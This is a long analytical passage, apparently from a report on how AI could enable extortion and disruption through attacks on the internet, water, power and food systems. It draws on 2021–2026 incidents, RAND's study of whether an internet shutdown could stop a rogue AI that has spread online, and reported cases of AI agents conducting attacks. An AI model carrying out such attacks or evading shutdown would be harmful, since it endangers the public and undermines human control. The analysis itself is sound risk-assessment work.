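Accidents are an imperfect guide to attacks, because nobody was working against the engineers at Amazon or CrowdStrike. An attacker who still had access could undo each repair, delete the saved settings or lock the staff out of their tools. A deliberate outage would probably last longer than an accidental one of the same size, though none of these cases shows how much longer.

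In both the CrowdStrike and NotPetya incidents, machines trusted an update from their supplier and installed it automatically. Somebody who took over the update system of a widely used program could reach millions of computers without an elite exploit or a worm. Rahul Madduluri had this route in mind, and it has already worked in one country, through M.E.Doc.

### When the repair causes the outage

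A run of failures in November 2026 made many people suspect an attack. Microsoft's email went down around 11 November. On 13 November a communications fault grounded flights across the United States for hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA's internal network had problems over the next few days. The US government said there was "zero" sign that the failures were connected or that criminals had caused them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

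AI may still have contributed to the failures. It is uncovering so many flaws that organisations are rushing to install patches, and a rushed patch can break the system it is meant to protect. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the NSA's outage, while Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own outage. Some of the systems were also old. In *What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026), Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber security official, described the aviation agency's systems as "ancient".

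CrowdStrike could have caught its error by sending the update to 1% of its customers' machines and waiting a day. With a security patch, though, the same precaution leaves the other 99% vulnerable for another day. As AI shortens the time attackers need, waiting becomes more dangerous, so defenders will probably wait less and cause more outages themselves.

McMillan also reports that the specialists who help companies after a break-in already have so much work that they are turning customers away. In a mass attack, thousands of victims would need them in the same week. Maersk rebuilt its network in ten days partly because it could afford to bring in help from around the world, but a clinic or a small water company would have to wait.

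### Could anyone shut down the whole internet?

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the research organisation RAND, asked whether the US government could switch off the internet to stop a dangerous AI that had already spread across it. Even a government would find this very hard, and the shutdown would probably be incomplete.

To stop routing, the government would have to control nearly all of the largest network companies at once, and most of them are probably outside the United States. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might reverse it automatically. Disabling the domain name system might be easier, because 12 organisations run its central servers and nine of them are based in the United States. However, those servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Other computers also store recent answers, so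 most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI that had stored the numerical addresses could connect without the domain name system.

Cutting the physical connections would be harder still. They include more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, satellites and private lines. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything in time to stop such an AI.

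But an extortionist does not need to disconnect everything. The same paper estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some groups of cables would disrupt most internet traffic. That would still be a huge operation involving well-guarded buildings in several countries, and traffic would start to find other routes. The paper is therefore good evidence against a total shutdown, but much weaker evidence against severe disruption lasting a few days.

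The finding also means that if an AI spread through the world's networks, governments could not count on stopping it by turning off the internet, although a hospital or power company could still disconnect itself.

### Does an extortionist need a working internet?

One argument that nobody would hold the internet to ransom is that victims could not pay while it was down. The attacker has to send a demand, negotiate and receive cryptocurrency, all of which normally happens online.

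The argument holds for a complete and lasting shutdown, and more strongly for an AI than for a person. An AI working over an ordinary connection, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, would lose contact with the machines it had taken over as soon as it cut the lines between them.

It works less well against smaller disruptions. Real outages leave most of the internet running, and a bitcoin payment is a short message that the victim can send from anywhere with a connection. An attacker can also cause a brief outage, restore service and threaten to do it again. Criminals have done this to individual companies for years. In August 2020, floods of traffic halted trading on New Zealand's stock exchange on four days in a row, apparently as part of an extortion campaign. These attackers could easily keep their side of the bargain, since they only had to stop sending traffic.

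The harder problem is finding someone to pay. No one owns the internet, and each company or government would benefit if another paid to restore it. An attacker who locked up a million separate computers would instead have to negotiate with a million victims. Halstead and Righetti list the cost of these negotiations as one reason criminals seldom use worms. AI could remove much of that cost, as the Claude extortion case and the Ransomware 3.0 prototype suggest. A worm that kept track of its keys and matched payments to machines would avoid WannaCry's worst business mistakes.

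An attacker seeking profit would therefore leave the internet running, lock the computers attached to it and keep the keys. Spreading too widely could still ruin the scheme, because the more countries the worm hit, the more police and security companies would hunt for its owner. The criminals behind Conficker, a worm from 2008, infected about 10 million computers, far more than they had intended, and attracted so much attention that they never dared to use them for a major attack.

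## Electricity and water: the 2026 attacks and the model of a $100 billion blackout

WannaCry and NotPetya damaged computers. An attacker who wants to cut off a town's water or electricity also has to change what pumps, valves and switches do, or alarm the owner into shutting them down. In July 2026 hackers attacked more than 100 internet-connected devices, most of them controllers, at American water and wastewater utilities, and some towns lost water pressure for a while. In the same month a cyberattack shut a small British power plant for four days, but nobody lost power.

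These incidents are the best recent evidence on the scenario's third condition, that an intrusion stops something people need. They are tiny compared with a national blackout, and GovAI has estimated how much more an attacker would have to do to cause one.

### From the office to the pump

A water company usually has an office network for email and billing and separate operational technology that runs the plant. Operators in a control room watch tank levels and pressures and send commands to programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which may be many miles away. Each PLC reads its sensors and switches its machines on or off according to a stored program. CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), a warning from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes typical jobs such as running the pumps that fill a reservoir and adding chemicals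 at the right rate. On a power grid, similar devices open and close breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect power lines.

A criminal who breaks into a water company's office network can stop it from sending bills, but the water keeps flowing. To reach the pumps, the criminal needs a route into the operational technology that controls them, such as the login of an engineer who works on both networks. The criminal must then work out how the plant operates, which is difficult because a controller may hold hundreds of numbered settings, and which of them matter depends on how somebody wired that site 15 years ago. Many plants also have separate protective devices that disconnect a machine before it overheats, and staff can often unplug a controller and run the pump by hand.

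Gaining access therefore often does not lead to an outage. In March 2019 attackers disrupted the firewalls of sPower, an American renewable energy company, which lost contact with about 500 megawatts of generation in Utah, Wyoming and California. No customers lost power, according to *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026). The same paper says a group called Dragonfly reached operational systems in the United States and Europe between 2015 and 2017 and obtained the logins needed to cause disruption, but apparently did not use them.

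An attack on the office network can still stop physical operations if the owner shuts them down as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline did in 2021. Separating the office and control networks also doesn't help if a PLC is itself on the internet. Small utilities often attach a cellular modem to a remote pump so that an employee can check it without driving there. An attacker who finds the modem's address can reach the PLC without going through the office network.

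### The water attacks of July

The first reports came from Minnesota on 26 July. More than 30 municipal systems there had trouble within days, and CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* soon reported attacks in a dozen or more states. Paganini's *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (2026), citing the agency's guidance of 21 August, reported that most of the affected devices were PLCs and that many had a direct cellular connection with no firewall. The hackers changed the devices' passwords and network addresses, which locked the owners out. In some cases they also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so operators could not tell that conditions had become unsafe.

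The effects varied a lot from town to town. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* describes the attacks on two Minnesota cities. In Braham, staff noticed that the well supplying the water tower was malfunctioning. They isolated the system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in 90 minutes. The tower normally holds enough water for two days, so residents noticed nothing. Plymouth found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, took them off the cellular network and ran the equipment by hand.

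The effects were worse in other places, where some utilities told customers to boil their water, according to Lyngaas (2026) in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*. The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (2026) also reports flooding and a loss of pressure at taps. When pressure drops, dirty water can seep into the pipes through cracks, so utilities tell people to boil water until tests come back clean. A boil-water notice therefore does not mean that anyone has poisoned the supply. Minnesota officials said the attacks had not affected the safety of drinking water there, according to MeriTalk's *CISA urges water utilities to disconnect exposed systems*.

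The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, and the 100 or so targets belonged to at most about 0.2% of them. The attackers showed that they could disturb many utilities in the same week, which partly meets the scenario's second condition. But they reached the easiest targets in the country, and storage tanks gave towns like Braham time to recover. The power grid has no comparable storage that could supply a whole city for two days.

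Locking the controllers is somewhat like a ransomware attack, because an attacker who has changed a password could demand money for it. No such demand is known, though, and Braham's 90-minute recovery suggests that a utility with a good backup would have little reason to pay. A utility without one might need days to rewrite the controller's program from old drawings.

### What is known about the attackers

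Officials suspected Iran from the beginning. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since February, and Iranian hackers had attacked American water equipment before. But in late July, neither the FBI nor Minnesota publicly named a culprit. The Next Web cites a CNBC report that three US agencies blamed Iran, but Paganini wrote at the end of August that officials had not formally attributed the attacks.

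The confusion may come from an earlier alert in July, when federal agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were targeting PLCs from several manufacturers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The agencies blamed Iran for a campaign but did not say who was behind each flooded pumping station.

The most detailed public case against Iran came on 30 November in Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026). In 2023 CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies have tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, mainly defaced controllers' screens with a political message. According to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), Unit 42 worked with Siemens' security team and traced more than 65 rented servers that the group had set up and rotated over 18 months. The servers carried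 the commercial software engineers use to program PLCs, and the group needed no malware of its own. Unit 42's finding is a company's assessment, and governments may have better evidence or different views.

Unit 42 also lists British water and energy organisations among the group's targets. It does not follow that CyberAv3ngers attacked the British power plant.

### Four days without a very small power plant

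The Telegraph reported on 22 August that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. The government confirmed that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator" but did not name the plant or blame anyone. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, called the generator "tiny" and said that nobody lost power (Envirotec, *Iran linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days*, 2026).

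The Financial Times identified it as a peaker, a plant that runs only when demand is high or the wind drops. Many peakers run for a few hours a week, so this one may have missed very little running time during the four days. Grid operators also keep spare capacity ready to cover the sudden loss of their largest power station. A government source told the Telegraph that the site was "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". It was too small for its owner to be legally required to report cyberattacks.

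The length of the shutdown matters more than the lost electricity. James Griffiths, a former GCHQ adviser, said in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) that four days could be a quick recovery, depending on how much the attackers had damaged. Nobody has said publicly how they got in. It is also unclear whether they stopped the generator themselves or the owner kept it off while checking the computers. If the owner kept it off, the case is much weaker evidence that hackers can control a power plant.

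Dan Bird of the security company Horizon3.ai thought a later attack might hit several small operators at once. That would be more worrying, because Britain has dozens of peakers and the grid may need many of them on a cold, windless evening. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, which sells security for industrial systems, had "medium confidence" that the same attacker was behind the British and American incidents.

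### What AI contributed

On 19 August the NSA, CISA, the FBI and two other US agencies published advisory AA26-231A. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) is the clearest official evidence that hackers are using AI against industrial equipment. Attackers used AI to write scripts (short programs) that exploit known weaknesses in a widely used family of Siemens controllers. They searched the internet for exposed devices, logged in where owners had left factory settings or weak passwords, and disguised their scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts could read and change a controller's memory.

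The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to make such tools. AI also let attackers quickly rewrite a script that a defence had blocked. The targets included factories and the energy, water, chemical and food sectors.

The agencies treated the activity in this advisory as separate from the July water attacks, although much of the news coverage ran the two together. They judged the activity against Siemens controllers to be mostly reconnaissance and practice for later disruption, and they reported no outage from it and named no attacker. CISA attributes the July attacks to exposed controllers, and Unit 42 thinks the attackers probably connected with standard engineering software. AI may have helped someone prepare those attacks, but nothing published so far shows that any town lost water pressure because of AI.

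Even so, AI removes an obstacle for attackers. In *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026), Mueller said that attackers used to need the device itself, or a long time with its technical manuals, to attack it successfully. A language model can explain the manual and write the program in an afternoon. Sabin's other experts agreed that attackers still get into these systems the same way, but AI lets more people exploit old weaknesses.

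Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security company Frenos, went further, telling Greig that reconnaissance is half the work of a disruptive attack and that the rest takes little effort after that. That seems right for crude disruption, such as stopping a pump or locking out its owner, and what happened in July is a good example. The claim seems too strong for attacks that must overcome protective devices or keep a plant down for long, because reading a controller's memory doesn't show how the machinery will behave when somebody changes that memory.

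Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reported on 1 September that Claude could help hackers develop ways to attack PLCs that water utilities and other industries use. Giving such help is easier than carrying out a whole attack alone, which Claude Mythos Preview sometimes did on AISI's Cooling Tower range. An agent can fail without consequences in a simulated plant, but in a real one a wrong command can trip a safety device and bring an engineer to the site. Still, a beginner may need only the kind of help Jones described to attack a controller that is on the internet with its factory password.

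### Blackouts that states have caused

On 23 December 2015, Russian hackers cut the power in parts of western Ukraine. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) describes this as the first documented cyberattack on operational technology to cause a large blackout. The hackers had spent at least six months inside the networks of three regional electricity companies. They started in the office networks, stole logins for the control systems, and then operated those systems manually to open breakers at dozens of substations while the operators watched. They also damaged the companies' computers to slow the repair. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand.

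A year later the same group, known as Sandworm, cut power to part of Kyiv with a program called Industroyer, which could send commands to breakers in the protocols that grid equipment uses. Its designers meant to cause an outage and then disable the tools for restoring power. In a 2019 analysis, the security firm Dragos found that the designers had also tried to switch off protective devices, which might have let equipment burn when the power returned, but a programming mistake made that part fail. Operators restored power in about an hour.

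| Blackout | Customers without power | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | About 230,000 | One to six hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Uncertain, perhaps 225,000 | About one hour |
| Caracas, January 2026 | No figure in Zonouz's account | No figure in Zonouz's account |

*Cybersecurity in Power Grids* gives a figure of 225,000 for the Kyiv attack, but that is also a common estimate for the 2015 attack, so someone may have confused the two.

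The third case is harder to judge. On 3 January 2026, Caracas lost power while US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Zonouz (2026), in *America hacked Venezuela’s grid to literally turn off the lights*, attributes the blackout to manipulated control systems rather than bombs or cut lines. Zonouz studies industrial security at Georgia Tech and can explain how such an attack could work, but the article offers no technical evidence that it happened in Caracas. If Zonouz is right, a major military power used hacking to cut a capital's power at a chosen moment, as special forces approached. The attackers needed darkness only for the raid, so they had no reason to keep the power off for a week.

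Zonouz and colleagues have also shown how malware on a controller could do lasting damage. It could switch breakers in a way that strains transformers and generators until they fail, while showing operators normal voltages. Repairs could take months. Nobody is publicly known to have done this to a power grid, though the Stuxnet malware used a similar deception against Iranian nuclear centrifuges.

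The United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026).

### What a $100 billion blackout would take

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack costing the United States $100 billion would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. It estimates that this would be about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused.

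A rough calculation gives a similar answer. A week without power for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours. That is about 12,000 times the 1.4 million customer-hours Ukraine would have lost in 2015 if all 230,000 customers had been without power for the full six hours. One customer is often a whole household, so the true ratio is probably somewhat lower, but still very large.

GovAI examined two ways an attacker could cause such a blackout. The first is to physically damage equipment that is slow to replace, such as large transformers. The second is to start a cascade, in which each line that fails pushes its load onto others until they disconnect too, and then keep the grid from recovering. Preventing recovery is essential because operators usually end a cascade quickly. The accidental blackout that hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025 affected more than 50 million people, but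 nearly all of them had power again by the next morning.

The researchers found no "single narrow technical bottleneck" in either method that an AI could remove to make the attack possible. An attacker mainly lacks the capacity to combine many skills against dozens to hundreds of targets at once. Power companies use different equipment and arrange it differently. The attacker has to get into each one, learn how it works, stay hidden, and be ready everywhere on the same day.

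Staying hidden gets much harder as the number of targets grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 1% chance per week of noticing the intruder, and that one discovery is enough to warn the rest. With *n* sites and *w* weeks of preparation, the chance that nobody notices is 0.99^(*n* × *w*).

| Sites | 1 week of preparation | 4 weeks | 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 82% | 27% |
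| 50 | 61% | 13% | 0.0002% |
| 200 | 13% | 0.03% | Practically zero |

Under this model, the attackers in Ukraine took a reasonable gamble when they prepared for about half a year at three companies. Preparing for as long at 50 companies would almost certainly fail. The model is pessimistic about the attackers' chances, since companies do not always share warnings and some would never notice an intrusion. But if AI agents cut the preparation from 26 weeks to one, an attack on 50 companies would have a better than even chance of success under the same model.

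Speed would help only if the agents also avoided detection, and Irregular's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra is still easy to detect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed some ability to coordinate, but they were targeting a single company's computers, which is much simpler than preparing to attack 50 power companies on the same afternoon. Still, the shortage GovAI identified is of skilled labour and organisation, and AI agents supply labour cheaply.

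### Why GovAI looks at $10 billion instead

AI companies have rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need costly protections. GovAI concludes that the $100 billion blackout is a poor trigger for measures aimed at that scenario alone. An AI that let people with modest skills black out a third of the country would probably let them do worse things in other fields, so the company should already have added protections. The strongest states may be able to carry out the attack without AI. Outside a war, they have good reason to expect retaliation or escalation, so making the attack easier for them might not change the risk much. In its study of worms, GovAI likewise estimated that the most capable attackers were among the least willing.

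That reasoning applies better to states than to extortionists or an AI acting for itself. A criminal gang also fears retaliation, but it can hide more easily than a country. The threat of retaliation might not deter an AI with no territory, although people could still switch it off.

GovAI considers grid attacks that cost $10 billion "qualitatively easier" and a more useful warning threshold. At its estimated rate of about $143 per person per day, a week-long outage affecting ten million people would cost $10 billion, as would an outage of a day and a half affecting 50 million. An accident came close to that in August 2003, when overgrown trees and a failed alarm system started a cascade of outages that cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

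An attacker aiming for $10 billion in damage could therefore start a cascade at a bad moment and let the failures spread through the grid. Operators would still recover in a day or two, and the attacker would not have to obstruct repairs. Nobody has managed even this by hacking, and the attacker would have to find the right moment and the right lines, but it would require attacking far fewer sites than the $100 billion version.

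### Lloyd's and its fifty generators

Lloyd's published a more dramatic scenario, *Business Blackout*, with researchers at the University of Cambridge in 2015. In it, malware hides in the control rooms of power stations in the north-eastern United States. On a chosen day, it takes control of 50 generators and burns them out. The grid collapses across 15 states and Washington, D.C., and 93 million people lose power. Some get it back within a day, while others wait for weeks. Lloyd's estimated the cost to the economy at $243 billion, and at more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

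Nearly the same number of people lose power in both studies, but Lloyd's lowest estimate comes to about $2,600 a person and GovAI's to $1,000. Part of the difference is that Lloyd's counted lost economic output over five years, including the slow recovery after power returned. It also assumed damage to machines that take a long time to replace.

The two studies also treat the coordination of the attack differently. Lloyd's wanted to know whether insurers could survive the claims, so it assumed that one hidden program could seize 50 generators on the same day, which it considered improbable but technologically possible. GovAI examined how attackers could do this and found that coordination was the main obstacle. Lloyd's figures therefore estimate the damage from a successful attack but are little help in judging how likely one is.

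### Speed, intensity and control

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that cyberattacks keep doing less harm than people expect because attackers have to trade off speed, intensity and control. An attacker who hurries learns less about the target, so the effects are likely to be weaker or harder to predict. Doing more damage takes longer to prepare and raises the risk that the victim notices too early or that the attack spreads beyond its intended target. Maschmeyer studied five disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine and found that this trade-off had limited all of them.

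The 2015 blackout was slow to prepare and stayed under the attackers' control, but it lasted only hours. Industroyer was more ambitious, but its most destructive part failed. NotPetya was quick and very destructive, and it spread beyond its makers' control and hit companies in Russia. The water attacks of 2026 fit the pattern, since the attackers reached many places at about the same time through the easiest openings and most of the damage was minor.

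AI should ease the trade-off mostly by making attacks faster. Skilled people need months to study unfamiliar equipment and write tools for it, and the August advisory suggests that AI is already shortening this work. AI could also increase the intensity of attacks, because an attacker could assign a separate agent to each power company instead of spreading a few experts across all of them. The historical record that sceptics cite comes entirely from a time when attackers had to ration expert labour, so it may be a poor guide to what happens when they no longer have to.

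Control will probably improve more slowly. Much of what an attacker needs to know about a plant, such as which valve sticks or what the night shift does when an alarm goes off, is not written down. An agent can learn some of this by watching, but that takes time, and experimenting on live equipment tends to attract attention. AI agents also create new control problems. On an ordinary server that controlled no heavy equipment, JadePuffer's agent lost the decryption key and deleted databases that its operator could have ransomed.

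A ransom depends mainly on the attacker's control over the blackout. An attacker who burns out a city's transformers cannot restore power in return for payment, and replacements may take months to arrive. A sustained cascade suits extortion better in principle, because the attacker causes the blackout by repeatedly undoing repairs and can end it by stopping. But the equipment that gives the attacker access also needs electricity and a network connection. Batteries at substations and mobile phone masts often last only hours, so in a long blackout the attacker could lose access before a ransom is agreed.

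The more practical plan would be to switch off one substation for ten minutes as proof, restore it, and threaten to switch off many more. That would need excellent control but very little damage. But the power company would then know that somebody was inside its network, and could disconnect its controllers and send staff to work the breakers by hand, as Ukraine's engineers did in 2015.

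## Farming and food: JBS, grain cooperatives and a grocery distributor

A ransomware attack can stop a food company without touching its machinery. In May 2021, one closed every American beef plant owned by JBS, the world's largest meat processor. That September, a different gang attacked NEW Cooperative, which stores grain and supplies animal feed in Iowa, as farmers were starting the harvest. In June 2025, an intrusion at United Natural Foods, a wholesale distributor, left shelves empty at Whole Foods and other American grocers.

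All three companies were moving food again within days or weeks. Shoppers had less choice and may have paid more, but the attacks did not cause hunger.

### Why criminals pick food companies

Farms often can't make up for a lost week later, as most factories can. Cows need milking every day even if the dairy has stopped collecting, and chickens keep eating and growing if the slaughterhouse can't take them on time. Ripe grain can stand in the field for a while, but every extra week exposes it to rain and wind. A food company therefore has to decide quickly whether to pay a ransom, which helps the extortionist. The pressure eases once the food has spoiled, because paying for a decryption key won't recover it.

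A few companies also handle much of the supply. The JBS shutdown halted about a fifth of American meat production, according to Bloomberg figures in a news report that the Minnesota House of Representatives reproduced. According to an industry report cited in the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Actors Targeting the Food and Agriculture Sector with Ransomware Attacks*, criminals choose large food businesses because they seem able to pay and small ones because they are easy to break into. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that the industry also has a lot of old equipment and industrial controls.

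### JBS pays after its plants reopen

JBS discovered the attack on Sunday 30 May 2021. A Russian-speaking gang had put ransomware on its network. In its first statement, the company said it had suspended the affected systems itself and that its backup servers were untouched.

The attack shut all of JBS's US beef plants and disrupted its pork and poultry plants, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Meat processor JBS paid $11 million in ransom to hackers* (Dissent, 2021). Plants in Canada and Australia also closed, some perhaps for only a day, while those in South America kept working. *JBS Paid $11 Million In Ransom to Cyber Criminals* (Pork Business) reported that every plant was fully operational by 3 June. JBS put its total loss at less than one day's production.

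On 9 June JBS disclosed that it had paid the equivalent of $11 million in bitcoin. IndustryWeek's *Meatpacking Giant JBS Says Paid $11 Million to Hackers in Ransomware Attack* (2021) quotes the company's statement that "the vast majority of the company's facilities were operational" when it paid. JBS said it wanted to avoid unforeseen problems and make sure no data had been stolen. The technology news site Verdict described the payment as a kind of insurance, since there was no evidence that the gang had customer data. But paying could not establish whether the gang had copied anything, so JBS was mostly paying for a promise from the gang.

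*Grocery Store Attacks Highlight a Growing Food Safety Concern—Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists JBS among companies whose production stayed shut until somebody paid a ransom. JBS's account contradicts this and is more believable on this point because, although the company had a motive to make the payment look like a precaution, thousands of workers and cattle sellers knew which plants were open.

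GAO also links the attack to a 25% spike in meat prices. Stopping a fifth of production for four days cuts a year's output by only about 0.2%, too little to explain a lasting rise of that size. Meat prices were already climbing in 2021 as restaurants reopened after the pandemic, so the attack was probably one of several causes.

### NEW Cooperative argues with its attackers

NEW Cooperative has more than 60 sites across Iowa. The BlackMatter gang demanded $5.9 million for a decryption tool and a promise not to publish stolen data, and threatened to double the price after five days, according to *BlackMatter Ransomware Group Ignores Own Rules, Attacks Iowa Grain Cooperative* (Gately, 2021).

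The negotiation became public by accident when somebody uploaded a sample of the ransomware to a public malware-analysis website and security researchers used it to get into the private chat. The cooperative warned the gang that its software handled about 40% of grain production and that 11 million animals depended on it for feed, according to ITPro's *BlackMatter demands $5.9 million ransom from Iowa farm cooperative*. The cooperative also said that CISA would want answers from it within 12 hours.

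BlackMatter had said it would not attack critical infrastructure, and the US government counts food and agriculture as critical. The gang replied that NEW Cooperative did not qualify as critical and kept demanding payment, as Verdict and SecurityWeek reported. A gang that reinterprets its own rules once it has a victim may also reinterpret its promise to restore the data. One security consultant advised the cooperative to confirm, before paying, that the attackers could recover its files.

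The cooperative had a reason to cite large numbers, because it was trying to frighten its attackers. Even if 40% of the country's grain did involve its software, farmers could still drive their combine harvesters without it. The more urgent problems were taking in farmers' deliveries of grain and getting feed to animals, since farms usually keep only days' worth of feed.

NEW Cooperative said it had taken its systems offline to contain the attack. It then found other ways to receive grain and distribute feed, according to Iowa State University's *Expert* (2021). In it, Doug Jacobson, director of the university's information security centre, used the case to argue for backup plans. A cooperative can weigh a truck and write the result on paper, although this is slow at the busiest time of the year. It is not publicly known how the company restored its computers or whether it paid the ransom.

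### Empty shelves at Whole Foods

United Natural Foods detected intruders on 5 June 2025 and shut down its entire network the next day, according to Food Trade News' *Cyberattack Hit Could Cost As Much As $425 Million At UNFI* (2025). The warehouses still had food, but the company could not process orders normally. Fortune (2025) reported that some shelves at a Whole Foods in New York were empty by 10 June. A food cooperative in Bellingham, Washington, whose main supplier was United Natural Foods, warned customers to expect bare shelves.

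United Natural Foods (UNFI) restored its main ordering platform within ten days and most distribution by late June, according to Modern Distribution Management's *UNFI Says Cyberattack Cost is up to $400M in Sales*. Security Affairs' *United Natural Foods Expects $400M revenue impact from June cyber attack* reported that the company estimated losses of $350 million to $400 million in sales and $50 million to $60 million in net income, and expected insurance to cover the losses.

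The company expected sales of about $31.7 billion for the year. It lost a little over 1% of that, or four to five average days' worth of sales, in a disruption that lasted about three weeks. It evidently kept delivering a good deal of food during those weeks. Some stores probably bought from its competitors, which would have shifted part of the lost sales to them.

Executives mentioned no ransom demand or payment when they discussed the losses with investors, according to the news site CyberScoop. The case may not have involved extortion, so it mainly shows how an intrusion can empty shelves.

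### Who switched off the machines

Much of the disruption in these cases came from the victims' own decisions. The same seems true of Fairlife, a dairy company owned by Coca-Cola. *Ransomware attack forces Coca-Cola to suspend US production at dairy unit* (Jones, 2026) reported that ransomware led to a halt in Fairlife's US production in July 2026. A gang later claimed responsibility. *Threat group claims credit for ransomware attack on Coca-Cola’s dairy unit* (Jones, 2026) reported that the gang had broken into earlier victims' systems through software flaws or stolen logins.

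| Company | What the attackers did | What the company stopped |
|---|---|---|
| JBS, 2021 | Put ransomware on its network | Affected computer systems, after which plants closed |
| NEW Cooperative, 2021 | Locked files and threatened to publish stolen data | Its own systems, to contain the attack |
| United Natural Foods, 2025 | Entered the network; the company gave few details | Its entire network |
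| Fairlife, 2026 | Reached some systems, including ones related to production | Apparently production at US plants, while Coca-Cola investigated |

A company that finds an intruder in its network cannot tell at first how far they have got, so shutting everything down is "a natural reaction", as an expert put it in Help Net Security's *US agricultural co-op hit by ransomware, expects food supply chain disruption*. Shutting down is often the right decision, because ransomware spreads quickly and a meat plant with unreliable records might ship unsafe food.

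Precautionary shutdowns make the scenario's third condition easier to meet, since an attacker can stop a factory without knowing how any of its machines work. But they also give the victim less reason to pay to have service restored, because a company with good backups can restart once it is satisfied that its network is clean. JBS had restarted most of its plants before it paid.

### The heated freezers

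In October 2026, hackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets. The Paris prosecutor's office counted around 700 victims. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reports that a similar attack on 2 November hit more than 50 stores in Belgium and smaller numbers in Sweden, Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Retailers said somebody had set their freezers to 50°C. The manager of one Swedish store told a broadcaster, "Heat is blowing into the freezers. Everything is ruined." GAO says the European attacks also caused fires.

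As in the American water attacks, the hackers in France used old devices that owners had left open to the internet. Danfoss and Copeland, which made some of them, said afterwards that the affected products were mostly discontinued and no longer received security updates. Danfoss had said in 2025 that supporting its old products would bring new legal duties under European cybersecurity law, so a law meant to make devices safer may have given the company a reason to stop supporting those already in shops.

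No group claimed responsibility for either wave, and no ransom demand is publicly known. Spoiled food would have given the attackers little to ransom, because payment can't restore it. An extortionist could instead warm the freezers in ten stores and threaten to do the same in the rest. The chain could respond by disconnecting its controllers, as a power company could, but that takes time and labour. One Belgian installation company sent out technicians from 1 a.m. and found that the affected units needed physical changes as well as new software.

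CISA, the FBI and three US government departments responded within days, telling food companies, hospitals and others with industrial refrigeration to use strong logins, install updates and remove unneeded remote access, according to Inklebarger (2026) in *It’s time to get serious about cyber security*.

### How common the attacks are

Companies exchange warnings through the Food and Agriculture Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Food and Ag-ISAC), which also counts ransomware attacks on the sector. It recorded 167 in 2023 and 212 in 2024, according to AgFunderNews' *Ransomware attacks on food and ag expected to rise* (2025). The center's 2026 report showed a further rise of nearly 23% in 2025, according to Johnson's *Food and ag sector weathers more ransomware attacks*. That implies about 260 attacks in 2025. Five gangs (Qilin, Akira, CL0P, Play and Lynx) carried out nearly half of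 them.

Attacks on all critical sectors rose by 82% that year, so food's share of the total fell by about a third. The ISAC counted 84 food-sector attacks in the first quarter of 2025, more than double the number a year earlier. Attacks then slowed to an average of about 59 a quarter for the rest of the year.

On 19 November, GAO reported up to 227 incidents for 2026. If that count runs to the publication date, the year is on pace for about 257, roughly level with 2025. But GAO may count incidents differently from the ISAC, and its data may stop earlier.

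All these counts are rough. The ISAC relies partly on public sources and on dark-web sites where gangs name their victims, so it can miss companies that pay quickly and quietly. Gangs also exaggerate. In December 2026 a group called Emperador demanded $80 million from Nestlé, the world's largest food maker, and advertised 51 gigabytes of stolen data, although its listing showed 17. Nestlé said its operations were running normally.

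### Has AI attacked the food supply?

Investigators do not appear to have publicly established that AI played a part in any 2026 attack on a farm, machinery maker or food company. On 15 November AGCO, which makes Massey Ferguson and Fendt tractors, detected an intruder in the business and manufacturing systems of its precision farming unit. The company expected delayed orders to hurt its results, but reported no sign that the attack had affected equipment already on farms. Hanson (2026), in *Nestlé Cyberattack Probe Latest in Growing List of Corporate Breaches*, found no public evidence linking AI to either this attack or the one on Nestlé.

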